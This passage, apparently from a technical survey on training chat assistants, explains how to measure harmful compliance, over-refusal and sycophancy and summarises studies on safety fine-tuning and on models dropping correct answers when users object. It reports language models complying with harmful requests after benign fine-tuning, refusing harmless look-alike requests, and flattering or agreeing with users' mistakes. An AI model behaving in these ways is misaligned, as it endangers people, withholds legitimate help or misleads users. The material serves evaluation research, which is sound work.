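Most of these experiments used isolated facts or single requests, so they don't show how much harm a typical chat log does. A developer can estimate that harm by collecting questions the base model answers reliably, leaving them out of the training data, and testing the model on them at several points during training, both with and without the dialogue data. Asking each question on its own separates this effect from the model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects.

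## Measuring harmful answers and needless refusals

Adding dialogue data to an instruction-tuning mixture can change how often an assistant helps with dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Researchers often combine these two rates into one "safety" score, sometimes with a measure of offensive language. Developers should measure all three separately because they can move in different directions.

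### Toxic wording, compliance and over-refusal

Toxic wording can be judged from the text alone. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* with OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 in 11 categories, such as hate and violence. They kept the highest score. Such a test might give a low score to a polite guide to poisoning someone and a high score to an essay that quotes a racist speech to criticize it.

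The attack success rate measures compliance with harmful requests:

attack success rate = harmful answers / harmful requests

The over-refusal rate uses a separate set of harmless requests:

over-refusal rate = refusals / harmless requests

Good tests of over-refusal use safe requests that look dangerous. XSTest includes words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds").

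The table compares three hypothetical models, all of which respond politely. The last column gives the share of requests each would handle correctly in a test with 500 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Toxic answers (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 16.7 |
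| Usually tells them apart | 0 | 20 | 5 | 82.5 |

The model that refuses every request has no practical use, but its attack success rate is zero, the best possible. It also gets the highest combined score because most of the test requests are harmful. The toxicity score doesn't distinguish between the models.

*Safety Mid-Training* varied the share of unsafe prompts in a training stage before instruction tuning. When all the prompts were unsafe, the attack success rate fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general ability dropped. A share of 25 percent gave the best balance.

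A model can also avoid harm by failing to give a sensible answer, as in many of the preferred replies in Anthropic's harmless dialogues. Counting refusals, useful answers and failures separately shows whether a low attack success rate comes from better judgment or from an inability to answer sensibly.

Some researchers also grade severity. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and reported both the average and the share that scored 5. The average alone doesn't show how many answers got the worst score. Two answers scored 1 and two scored 5 have the same average as four answers scored 3.

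### How judges and classifiers err

Comparing a model before and after training doesn't necessarily cancel out a classifier's mistakes. If a share h of the answers is really harmful, the classifier flags

t · h + f · (1 − h)

where t is the share of harmful answers it catches and f is the share of acceptable answers it flags by mistake. Suppose 5 percent of answers are harmful both before and after training, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them. If the new model's style raises the mistaken flags from 2 to 7 percent, the measured rate climbs from 6.4 to about 11.2 percent although the model is no more harmful.

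Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, found signs of this problem. They trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples, split equally among English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier then flagged 17.9 percent of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2 percent, averaged over three seeds. The change in English was too small to detect.

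Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers from one of the seeds without knowing which model had written them. They found increases in harmful answers of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 percentage points, compared with 14.1 from the classifier. The rise was therefore probably real, but the classifier overestimated it. One author also read answers blind and found small increases that could have been due to chance.

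The classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the tuned model's Korean answers to harmless requests. If all those extra flags were mistakes, and mistakes rose by the same amount on harmful requests, the real rise in harmful answers would be 7.2 points instead of 12.7. This check takes almost no extra work, because developers already need the harmless requests to measure over-refusal. The correction is rough, because a model that refuses less also answers more borderline questions, so some of the extra flags may be right.

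A different classifier might not have helped. The researchers labeled 30 Korean answers themselves and compared their labels with those of four classifiers. The classifier they used matched their labels on 24 answers, and the other three matched on 18, 20 and 22. One of those three matched on only 11 of 30 English answers.

Human readers disagree too. When Nikkumbh and colleagues repeated the experiment with IBM's Granite 4.1, one reader marked 83 of 150 answers unsafe before training and 84 after, while the classifier's count for the same answers rose from 31 to 66. Two of the other three readers found a rise, on a smaller set of requests. Readers need written rules about what counts as harmful, with examples of borderline answers, before they start.

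A classifier's training data can also cause errors. Bianchi and colleagues trained one only on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. Adding 2,000 helpful OpenAssistant examples, labeled harmless, fixed this. The researchers counted some refusals by checking whether an answer began with "No" or "I am sorry", which misses refusals that open differently.

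Taking the majority vote of several judges can reduce errors. If three judges each made independent mistakes on 20 percent of answers, the majority would be wrong on 10.4 percent. Real judges often make the same mistakes, for instance when they all misjudge answers in an unfamiliar style, so the actual benefit is smaller.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could make a chat model less safe. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both already trained to refuse harmful requests, on 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories. Both models complied with more of these requests after further training on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, though the increase was smaller than after training on harmful examples.

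The researchers suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that learning to be helpful may itself conflict with refusing. The control by Fraser and colleagues counts against the second explanation. A model trained on its own answers to harmless requests was still being trained to be helpful, yet it stayed much safer than one trained on the original answers. Forgetting fits this result better, since training on a model's own answers changes the model less. Each training example in the 2023 experiments had a single exchange, so the experiments don't show whether longer conversations do more or less damage.

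How much safety a model loses depends on the training settings. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. Raising the learning rate tenfold greatly increased the loss of safety in most cases, but it usually improved task accuracy too. A developer who tunes the learning rate by task accuracy alone could therefore choose a less safe model without noticing.

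The language of the data also matters. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless English examples with a language model's help, checked them by hand, and translated them into eight other languages. They trained six small chat models on each version, with three seeds, and tested them on 440 harmful requests in English and in the language of the training data. The table shows the percentage of requests that the three smallest models complied with.

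| Model | Training language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Same-language requests, before | Same-language requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
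| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

After training, Gemma complied with far more harmful requests and Qwen with fewer. Qwen's change may not be an improvement, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests, which suggests that its answers were getting worse overall. The size of Gemma's change depended on the training settings. With about a quarter of the effective learning rate, its compliance with English requests rose to between 37 and 45 percent.

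Testing only in English would have missed one of the largest effects. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model hardly changed when the researchers trained and tested it in English, but after training on the Portuguese data, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. An automatic judge scored translations of the answers, so some of the changes could be measurement error, as in the Korean experiment.

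Leaving a language out of the training data doesn't prevent harmful answers in that language. When Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the classifier still flagged about 18 percent of the Korean answers. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between general ability scores and compliance, so those scores aren't a reliable warning.

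Developers who start from a base model have no earlier refusal training to lose, but the training mixture matters just as much. *Safety Mid-Training* compares Qwen3 base models trained on about 10,000 examples written by a stronger model. The 8-billion-parameter model had an attack success rate of 20.4 percent with only general examples, 10.5 percent with half general and half safety examples, and 7.0 percent with only safety examples. The 4-billion-parameter model's rates were 29.1, 22.8 and 26.8 percent, so it was slightly less safe with only safety examples than with the half-and-half mixture.

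### What a few hundred safety examples do

Refusals in conversation logs make the models trained on them somewhat more cautious. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on ShareGPT inherit some of ChatGPT's caution, and that Vicuna, for example, refuses to explain how to kill someone. A developer who relies on such logs for refusals doesn't control how many there are or which topics they cover.

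To study deliberate safety training, the researchers took 20,000 Alpaca examples and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers. The requests came from an Anthropic dataset, but its original answers rarely included a reasonable refusal, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write new ones. Most of the new answers were refusals. They trained two LLaMA base models and a Falcon base model on these mixtures, with similar results for all three.

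Without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave to malicious instructions were unsafe. Average harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, or 2.4 to 4.8 percent of the mixture. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by no more than a point. The AlpacaEval win rate was 30.2 percent without safety examples and 33.0 percent with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error.

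With 2,000 safety examples, about 9 percent of the training mixture, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest requests. Neither the general benchmarks nor AlpacaEval showed this problem, since few of their requests look dangerous. With only 50 requests, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but the over-refusal is too common to be due to chance.

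Training on questions, such as how to break into a house, reduced harmful answers less than training on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. Even the model without safety training usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but models were more likely to comply when told to write an argument for the claim. A test that uses only one kind of phrasing can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

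Larger projects have reported less conflict between safety and helpfulness. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, tested increasing amounts of safety data. According to Bianchi and colleagues, this data didn't significantly reduce helpfulness when there was enough helpfulness data alongside it. Removing the safety data in the Tülu 3 ablation greatly reduced safety and left other scores almost unchanged. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 examples that combines harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, and found that adding more of it kept improving safety without reducing general ability.

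The right proportion of safety data depends on the size of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion than 70-billion-parameter models to be comparably safe. It was also harder to reduce harmful answers in smaller models without increasing false refusals. A proportion that works for a small test model may therefore be higher than a large model needs.

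### Safety datasets that make models less safe

Despite these results, adding a dataset labeled "safety" may not make a model safer. In their 2026 experiments, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples, using two well-known public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the seven training tasks and three safety tests. "Selected" examples were chosen by the DataRx method.

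| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Random BeaverTails examples nearly tripled the attack success rate of the Llama model, while the same number of Aegis examples cut it by more than half. In another test, on school mathematics, raising the share of BeaverTails made the models even less safe. Small amounts of Aegis greatly lowered the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

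The likely cause is the reference answers in public safety datasets, which can comply with harmful requests. In one of the researchers' examples, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food, and the "safe" reference answer starts to explain how. The model already refused that request, so training on the reference answer would make it worse.

DataRx is designed to avoid such examples. It first gives each pair of request and answer a refusal score, based on the model's internal representation h of the text:

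refusal score = similarity(h, typical refusal) − similarity(h, typical harmful answer)

The score is averaged over all the layers of the network. DataRx then ranks each candidate by

refusal score of the reference answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

A high value means the example contains a clear refusal where the model would have complied. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the reference refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own answer scored −0.10, a difference of 0.24. In the insect example, the reference answer scored −0.11 and the model's own refusal scored 0.16, a difference of −0.27.

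The gap between random and selected examples overstates the value of this ranking, because DataRx also discards everything except refusals of harmful requests. A simpler method that picks such refusals evenly across topics lowered the Llama model's rate with BeaverTails from 59.2 to 27.9 percent, which is still worse than the 20.2 percent without any safety data. Much of the improvement therefore comes from removing bad answers, which a developer can do with an ordinary classifier and some reading.

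A cleaner experiment supports focusing training on the model's weaknesses. The researchers divided harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely produced lower attack success rates in all three models. Since the refusals were identical, the choice of requests must have caused the difference.

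Choosing the Aegis examples with the longest answers raised the Llama model's attack success rate to 53.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for random examples. Developers who treat length as a sign of quality when filtering conversations should exempt the safety data, since good refusals are often short.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model trained on suspicious-looking requests paired only with refusals can learn to refuse requests because they look suspicious. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested a remedy on two Llama chat models. They gave each model 5,000 disguised harmful requests and collected 64 answers per request. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. They kept the requests that the model sometimes answered harmfully and sometimes safely, and used one of the model's own safe answers to each as the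 training target.

They then trained on either the half of these requests that the model failed most often or a random half. In a second version of each run, they alternated the harmful requests with an equal number of harmless look-alikes, which the model had answered. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model as percentages, with refusals of look-alikes measured on two separate tests.

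| Training data | Attack success rate | Look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 / 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 / 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 / 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 / 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Random half + look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 / 39.8 | 16.7 |

Across both versions, the look-alikes cut refusals of such requests from 74–84 percent to 30–51 percent. The attack success rate rose from 2.1 to 5.1 percent with the hardest requests and from 3.1 to 7.9 percent with the randomly chosen ones. The hardest requests gave more protection but caused more needless refusals than the random ones.

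Training only on ordinary harmless requests barely changed how often the model refused plain requests, so most of the over-refusal came from training on harmful requests and their refusals. Adding look-alikes to the training data only partly reduced it, and the model still refused many more harmless requests than it had at the start. The 3-billion-parameter model over-refused even more, refusing 52 to 72 percent of look-alikes even after mixed training.

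Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often suspicious-looking requests are really harmful and how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. For suspicious-looking requests, the average cost is

q · c · attack success rate + (1 − q) · over-refusal rate

where q is the share that is harmful and c is the cost of a harmful answer, counted in needless refusals. With the hardest half and the first look-alike test, adding look-alikes raises the attack success rate by 3.0 points and lowers over-refusal by 34.8. If half of the suspicious requests are harmful, adding them is better unless a harmful answer is more than about 12 times as bad as a needless refusal. Compared with no safety training at all, the mixed version is better only if it is more than about 4 times as bad. If just one suspicious request in ten is harmful, these thresholds rise to about 104 and 37.

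Adding a small number of the model's own refusals can also reduce flagged answers. Nikkumbh and colleagues added 47 of Tiny Aya's refusals to the 1,800 harmless examples, either once or in five copies. In the two seeds used for this comparison, the classifier flagged 15.5 and 18.9 percent of Korean answers without the refusals, about 8 percent with one copy and about 6 percent with five. Refusals of harmless English requests rose from 6 percent to about 15 percent with either one copy or five. The classifier may be passing some answers because they contain familiar refusal phrases, and no human readers checked these answers.

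### Choosing the dose

The percentages in these experiments don't transfer directly to a mixture of long conversations, because refusals are short. Suppose refusals average 50 tokens and make up 3 percent of the replies. They would account for about 2.3 percent of the trained tokens alongside Alpaca's 65-token answers, but only 0.4 percent alongside ShareGPT's replies, which average 358 tokens. If the software weights all tokens equally, the same number of refusals could have a much weaker effect in a dialogue mixture. Token share isn't an exact measure of that effect either, because the opening words of a reply largely decide whether it is a refusal. The developer therefore has to test several amounts.

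A practical procedure is as follows:

1. **Build the tests first.** Collect direct and disguised harmful requests, harmless look-alikes, and ordinary requests, in every language the assistant will serve. Include both questions and instructions, and keep all of them out of the training data. With 250 look-alikes and an over-refusal rate of 10 percent, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so a smaller set will miss moderate changes.
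2. **Measure the mixture without added safety data.** The conversations may already contain refusals, or may have weakened those of an existing chat model. If the model has become less safe, the developer can also look for the harmless examples responsible.
3. **Clean the safety examples.** Remove reference answers that comply with a harmful request, and read a sample of what remains. Give priority to requests that the current model answers harmfully, but keep some easier ones, since training only on the hardest can increase over-refusal.
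4. **Add look-alikes with full, useful answers.** One for each harmful request is a reasonable starting point. They should resemble the harmful requests in topic, wording and format, because an ordinary request for a recipe gives the model no practice with difficult cases.
5. **Train at several doses.** For a mixture of short answers, 0, 1, 2.5, 5 and 10 percent of the examples would cover the range in which Bianchi's team saw both the benefit and the harm. Mixtures of long conversations may need more. Keep the ratio of look-alikes fixed at first, then vary it at the most promising dose, and use more than one seed.
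6. **Choose by limits set in advance.** Decide the highest acceptable over-refusal rate before seeing the results, then take the smallest dose that brings the attack success rate below its own limit. If no dose meets both limits, change the examples or the ratio before adding more data.
7. **Have people check the chosen model.** Native speakers should read answers from before and after training without knowing which is which, including answers to harmless requests.

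The experiments behind this procedure mostly tested single requests. An assistant trained on dialogue also needs tests in which a harmful purpose becomes clear only after several messages, and tests in which a user explains that a suspicious-sounding request is harmless. If the assistant still refuses after that explanation, it counts as over-refusal.

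## Measuring agreement with users' mistakes

A good assistant changes its answer when a user gives it a reason to, but many assistants also abandon correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model apologized and changed its answer to India. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses this exchange to illustrate sycophancy, or agreeing with or flattering a user in a way that makes answers less accurate or candid.

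A model can know an answer and still abandon it because it works out each reply from the whole conversation so far, including the user's objection. People usually object when something is wrong, so the objection makes the model more likely to apologize and name a different country. If the user asked again in a new chat, the model would probably say China. Factual tests that ask each question on its own therefore can't detect the problem.

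### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is to put a wrong claim in the question. Sharma and colleagues added sentences such as "I think the answer is India, but I'm really not sure" to factual questions and compared accuracy with and without them. Of the five assistants they tested in 2023, Llama 2 lost the most accuracy, up to 27 percent, and GPT-4 was the least affected.

A second test objects after the model has answered. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions, but an apology isn't the same as a changed answer, so researchers should count the two separately. They should also challenge wrong answers, because a model that never changed its mind would look perfect on a test that challenged only correct ones. SycEval, a test from 2025, reports two rates:

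regressive rate = correct answers changed to wrong ones / challenges to correct answers

progressive rate = wrong answers changed to correct ones / challenges to wrong answers

Only the regressive rate measures sycophancy. Comparing it with the progressive rate shows whether the model distinguishes good corrections from bad ones.

Opinion tests work differently because their questions have no correct answer. In a well-known set from 2022, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks the model to choose between two positions on the same subject. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) calls this set the Perez test. The score is the percentage of answers that side with the user. A model that ignored the biography would score about 50 percent, so 50 is the neutral point.

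Flattery in personal advice is harder to score. A test called ELEPHANT uses open-ended requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An LLM judge marks whether each answer validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's account of the situation without question. These behaviors are sometimes appropriate, so it helps to compare models with people. Human replies to the advice questions were validating 19 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 percent for the instruction-tuned models in Yang's study.

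### Do people's preferences reward agreement?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and preference training teaches models to supply such answers. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in the helpful half of Anthropic's dialogues. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and fitted this model to the crowdworkers' choices:

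P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α_i · φ_i)

Here φ_i is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures how much that feature matters when the other features are equal. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply won. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, so agreement would raise a reply's chance of winning from 50 to at most about 56 percent. Truthful replies were also more likely to win.

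They then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they had it score a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a reply that explained the mistake. The explanation usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

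Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 replies by its score reduced two of the three measured forms of sycophancy. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. The 2023 paper is therefore good evidence that preference data can reward agreement, but it doesn't show that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy.

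It also counts agreement the same way whether the user is right or wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these cases in three preference datasets. An LLM judge scored every reply from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, and labeled each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. Their main measure is

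agreement gap = P(preferred reply more agreeable) − P(preferred reply less agreeable)

The table gives this gap in percentage points. Community Alignment is a newer dataset with annotators from five countries.

| User's claim | Anthropic's dialogues | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
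| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest. In Anthropic's dialogues, the more agreeable reply won about 59 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues found in the same data. Much of this preference comes from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

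The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the gap was largest when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Training on Arena votes could therefore teach a model to endorse bad behavior, even though the dataset's overall gap looks small. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. The datasets differ in their voters, prompts and instructions, so these results don't show which difference matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. They also warn that even appropriate agreement could teach a model to associate agreeing with reward more broadly.

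An LLM judge used in training can also make a model agree with users' mistakes more often. The same researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, using a judge whose instructions either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, models whose judge emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Developers who use a judge to label preference pairs should still check how it rates supportive answers that leave a mistake uncorrected.

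### How far a claim moves an answer

A model may keep its answer because it gave the user's claim little weight or because it was very sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated these possibilities using multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each option directly. For questions the model gets right on its own, they define

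gap = log p(correct answer) − log p(suggested wrong answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The gap measures how strongly the model favors its answer over one particular alternative. The push measures how much the claim reduces that gap. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable option, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose two models answer the rice question with and without the words "I think the answer is India" in the prompt. They assign the remaining probability to two other countries.

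| Model | Claim | p(China) | p(India) | Gap | Push | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 | – | China |
| A | India | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.63 | China |
| B | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | – | China |
| B | India | 0.24 | 0.61 | −0.93 | 1.63 | India |

The claim has the same influence on both models, but only model B changes its answer. Counting changed answers would therefore make model A look less sycophantic, when it is only firmer. The same firmness would also make model A keep its wrong answers when a user correctly suggests a different one.

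Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models came from five families, each with a base model and at least one version after instruction tuning or preference training. This training increased the typical lead of a model's answer by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy on general exam questions changed by only a few points. Models with larger leads changed their answers less often when the question contained a wrong claim, even though they gave the claim no less weight.

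Base models already gave some weight to a claim in the question, and more if it came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Across ten such comparisons on four datasets, the later model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of this influence comes from mentioning an answer rather than from trust in the speaker. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim. A test should therefore include a neutral mention of the wrong answer as a control.

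The pattern changed when the user responded to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Three of the four available base models gave usable results, and these mostly kept their answers. They abandoned at most 20 percent of correct answers at each level of firmness, except for Qwen2.5 on its less certain answers. The final versions abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6 and 52 percent of the fifth they held most firmly.

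Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the trained models switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence changed only 12 to 52 percent when it came before the question. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers when tested after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. Qwen2.5 Instruct changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so instruction tuning doesn't have to make a model this compliant.

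These experiments measure the first token of a multiple-choice answer and include only one objection, so their results may not apply to a model that reasons before replying. The base models also had to respond in a chat format they hadn't learned, and some may have kept their answers by repeating the preceding text. Still, the consistent difference between base and trained models is good evidence that later training makes models more likely to change their answers when users object.

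### Scores after each stage of training

Yang and colleagues compared how SFT and preference training affect sycophancy in three open model families: Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. The preference stage is DPO for Tülu and Olmo and a related method for SmolLM3. They ran the same three tests on each family after each stage. In the table, higher scores mean more sycophancy.

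| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, regressive | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, regressive | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, regressive | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
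| Perez, opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In these recipes, most of the measured sycophancy was present before preference training. After SFT, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

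The 92 percent figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training because it measures opinion scores from zero instead of from the neutral 50. Tülu 3's opinion score was 22.1 points above neutral in the base model, 34.8 after SFT and 42.0 after DPO. Measured from neutral, 83 percent of the final excess was present before DPO began, and SFT had added about 30 percent of the final excess. The effect also depends on the training recipe. Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, whose scores rose on all three tests. Its largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

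Olmo 3's increases during DPO are much smaller than the more than twofold rise that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found at the same stage. The results may differ because sycophancy tests apply pressure in different ways. Developers should therefore use more than one test before concluding that a preference stage is harmless.

Tülu 3 also became better at telling good corrections from bad ones. From the base model to DPO, its regressive rate fell from 59.0 to 45.1 percent, while its progressive rate rose from 64.6 to 78.5 percent. The Olmo 3 base model changed correct answers 78.4 percent of the time and wrong ones 65.7 percent of the time. Comparisons between the two rates are only approximate, because the progressive rate comes from questions the model first got wrong, which are probably harder.

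### Why the two studies describe base models differently

Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up 59 to 78 percent of their correct answers when challenged, while Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept theirs. The results probably differ mainly because of how the challenges were worded. In Yang's version of SycEval, every challenge named a specific wrong answer, and some added a false claim of expertise, an invented argument or a made-up journal article. Half of the challenges also came before the question, and Yao's team had found that base models respond to claims placed there.

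The studies agree more closely where their tests are more alike. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3. Yao's team found that Llama switched its answer about half the time when the user then named an alternative, fairly close to Yang's 59.0 percent. Both studies also found that Tülu 3 gave way to users less after DPO than after SFT.

The prompt format may have raised the base models' scores further. After the user's objection, Yang's team ended the prompt with "Revised Answer:". A model trained only to continue text could plausibly follow this with a different answer. Many base-model responses were also malformed, and the researchers had to filter them before scoring.

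Neither study separated the effect of dialogue data from that of other training data. Both compared whole stages of training, and SFT mixtures contain mathematics, code and safety examples as well as conversations. To find out whether the conversations make a model more likely to give in when users object, a developer would have to train one version with them and one without, then test both with the same objections.

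### Which datasets score highest

Yang and colleagues tried to trace sycophancy to particular datasets. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each training example aligned with that direction. The table shows selected results for two families. A score of zero is the average across the sampled training data, and scores are comparable only within a column.

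| Training data | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Persona data, school mathematics | +0.168 | +0.072 |
| Persona data, code | +0.164 | +0.047 |
| OpenMathInstruct 2 (mathematics) | +0.137 | +0.069 |
| FLAN | +0.122 | +0.017 |
| WildChat | +0.041 | +0.008 |
| OpenAssistant | −0.016 | −0.020 |
| All sampled SFT data | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| All sampled preference data | +0.066 | +0.001 |

The four highest-scoring datasets in each of the three families came from SFT, and persona-related sets tended to score highest. The two conversation datasets in the table scored below the SFT average in both families. On this measure, real conversations don't appear to be the main source of sycophancy.

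The measure may reflect tone as well as agreement. A typical high-scoring example is a question about how much Mr. Johnson will spend on a fun day at the pool with his three children, in which nobody makes a mistake for the assistant to endorse. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring datasets often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". They also tested on 20 prompts whether strengthening the direction made models more sycophantic. An LLM judge's sycophancy score rose from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3 but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for Olmo 3, so the Olmo ranking has much weaker support.

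The researchers also argue that SFT matters more because models see 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training. This comparison probably understates the effect of preference training, because DPO trains models on the difference between two answers. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so the pairs pushed the models slightly in that direction.

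Yang and colleagues also caution that human preferences could have shaped the SFT answers indirectly, because stronger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. The study can't rule this out. The three models studied are also small, and all the tests were in English.

### Training on warmer replies

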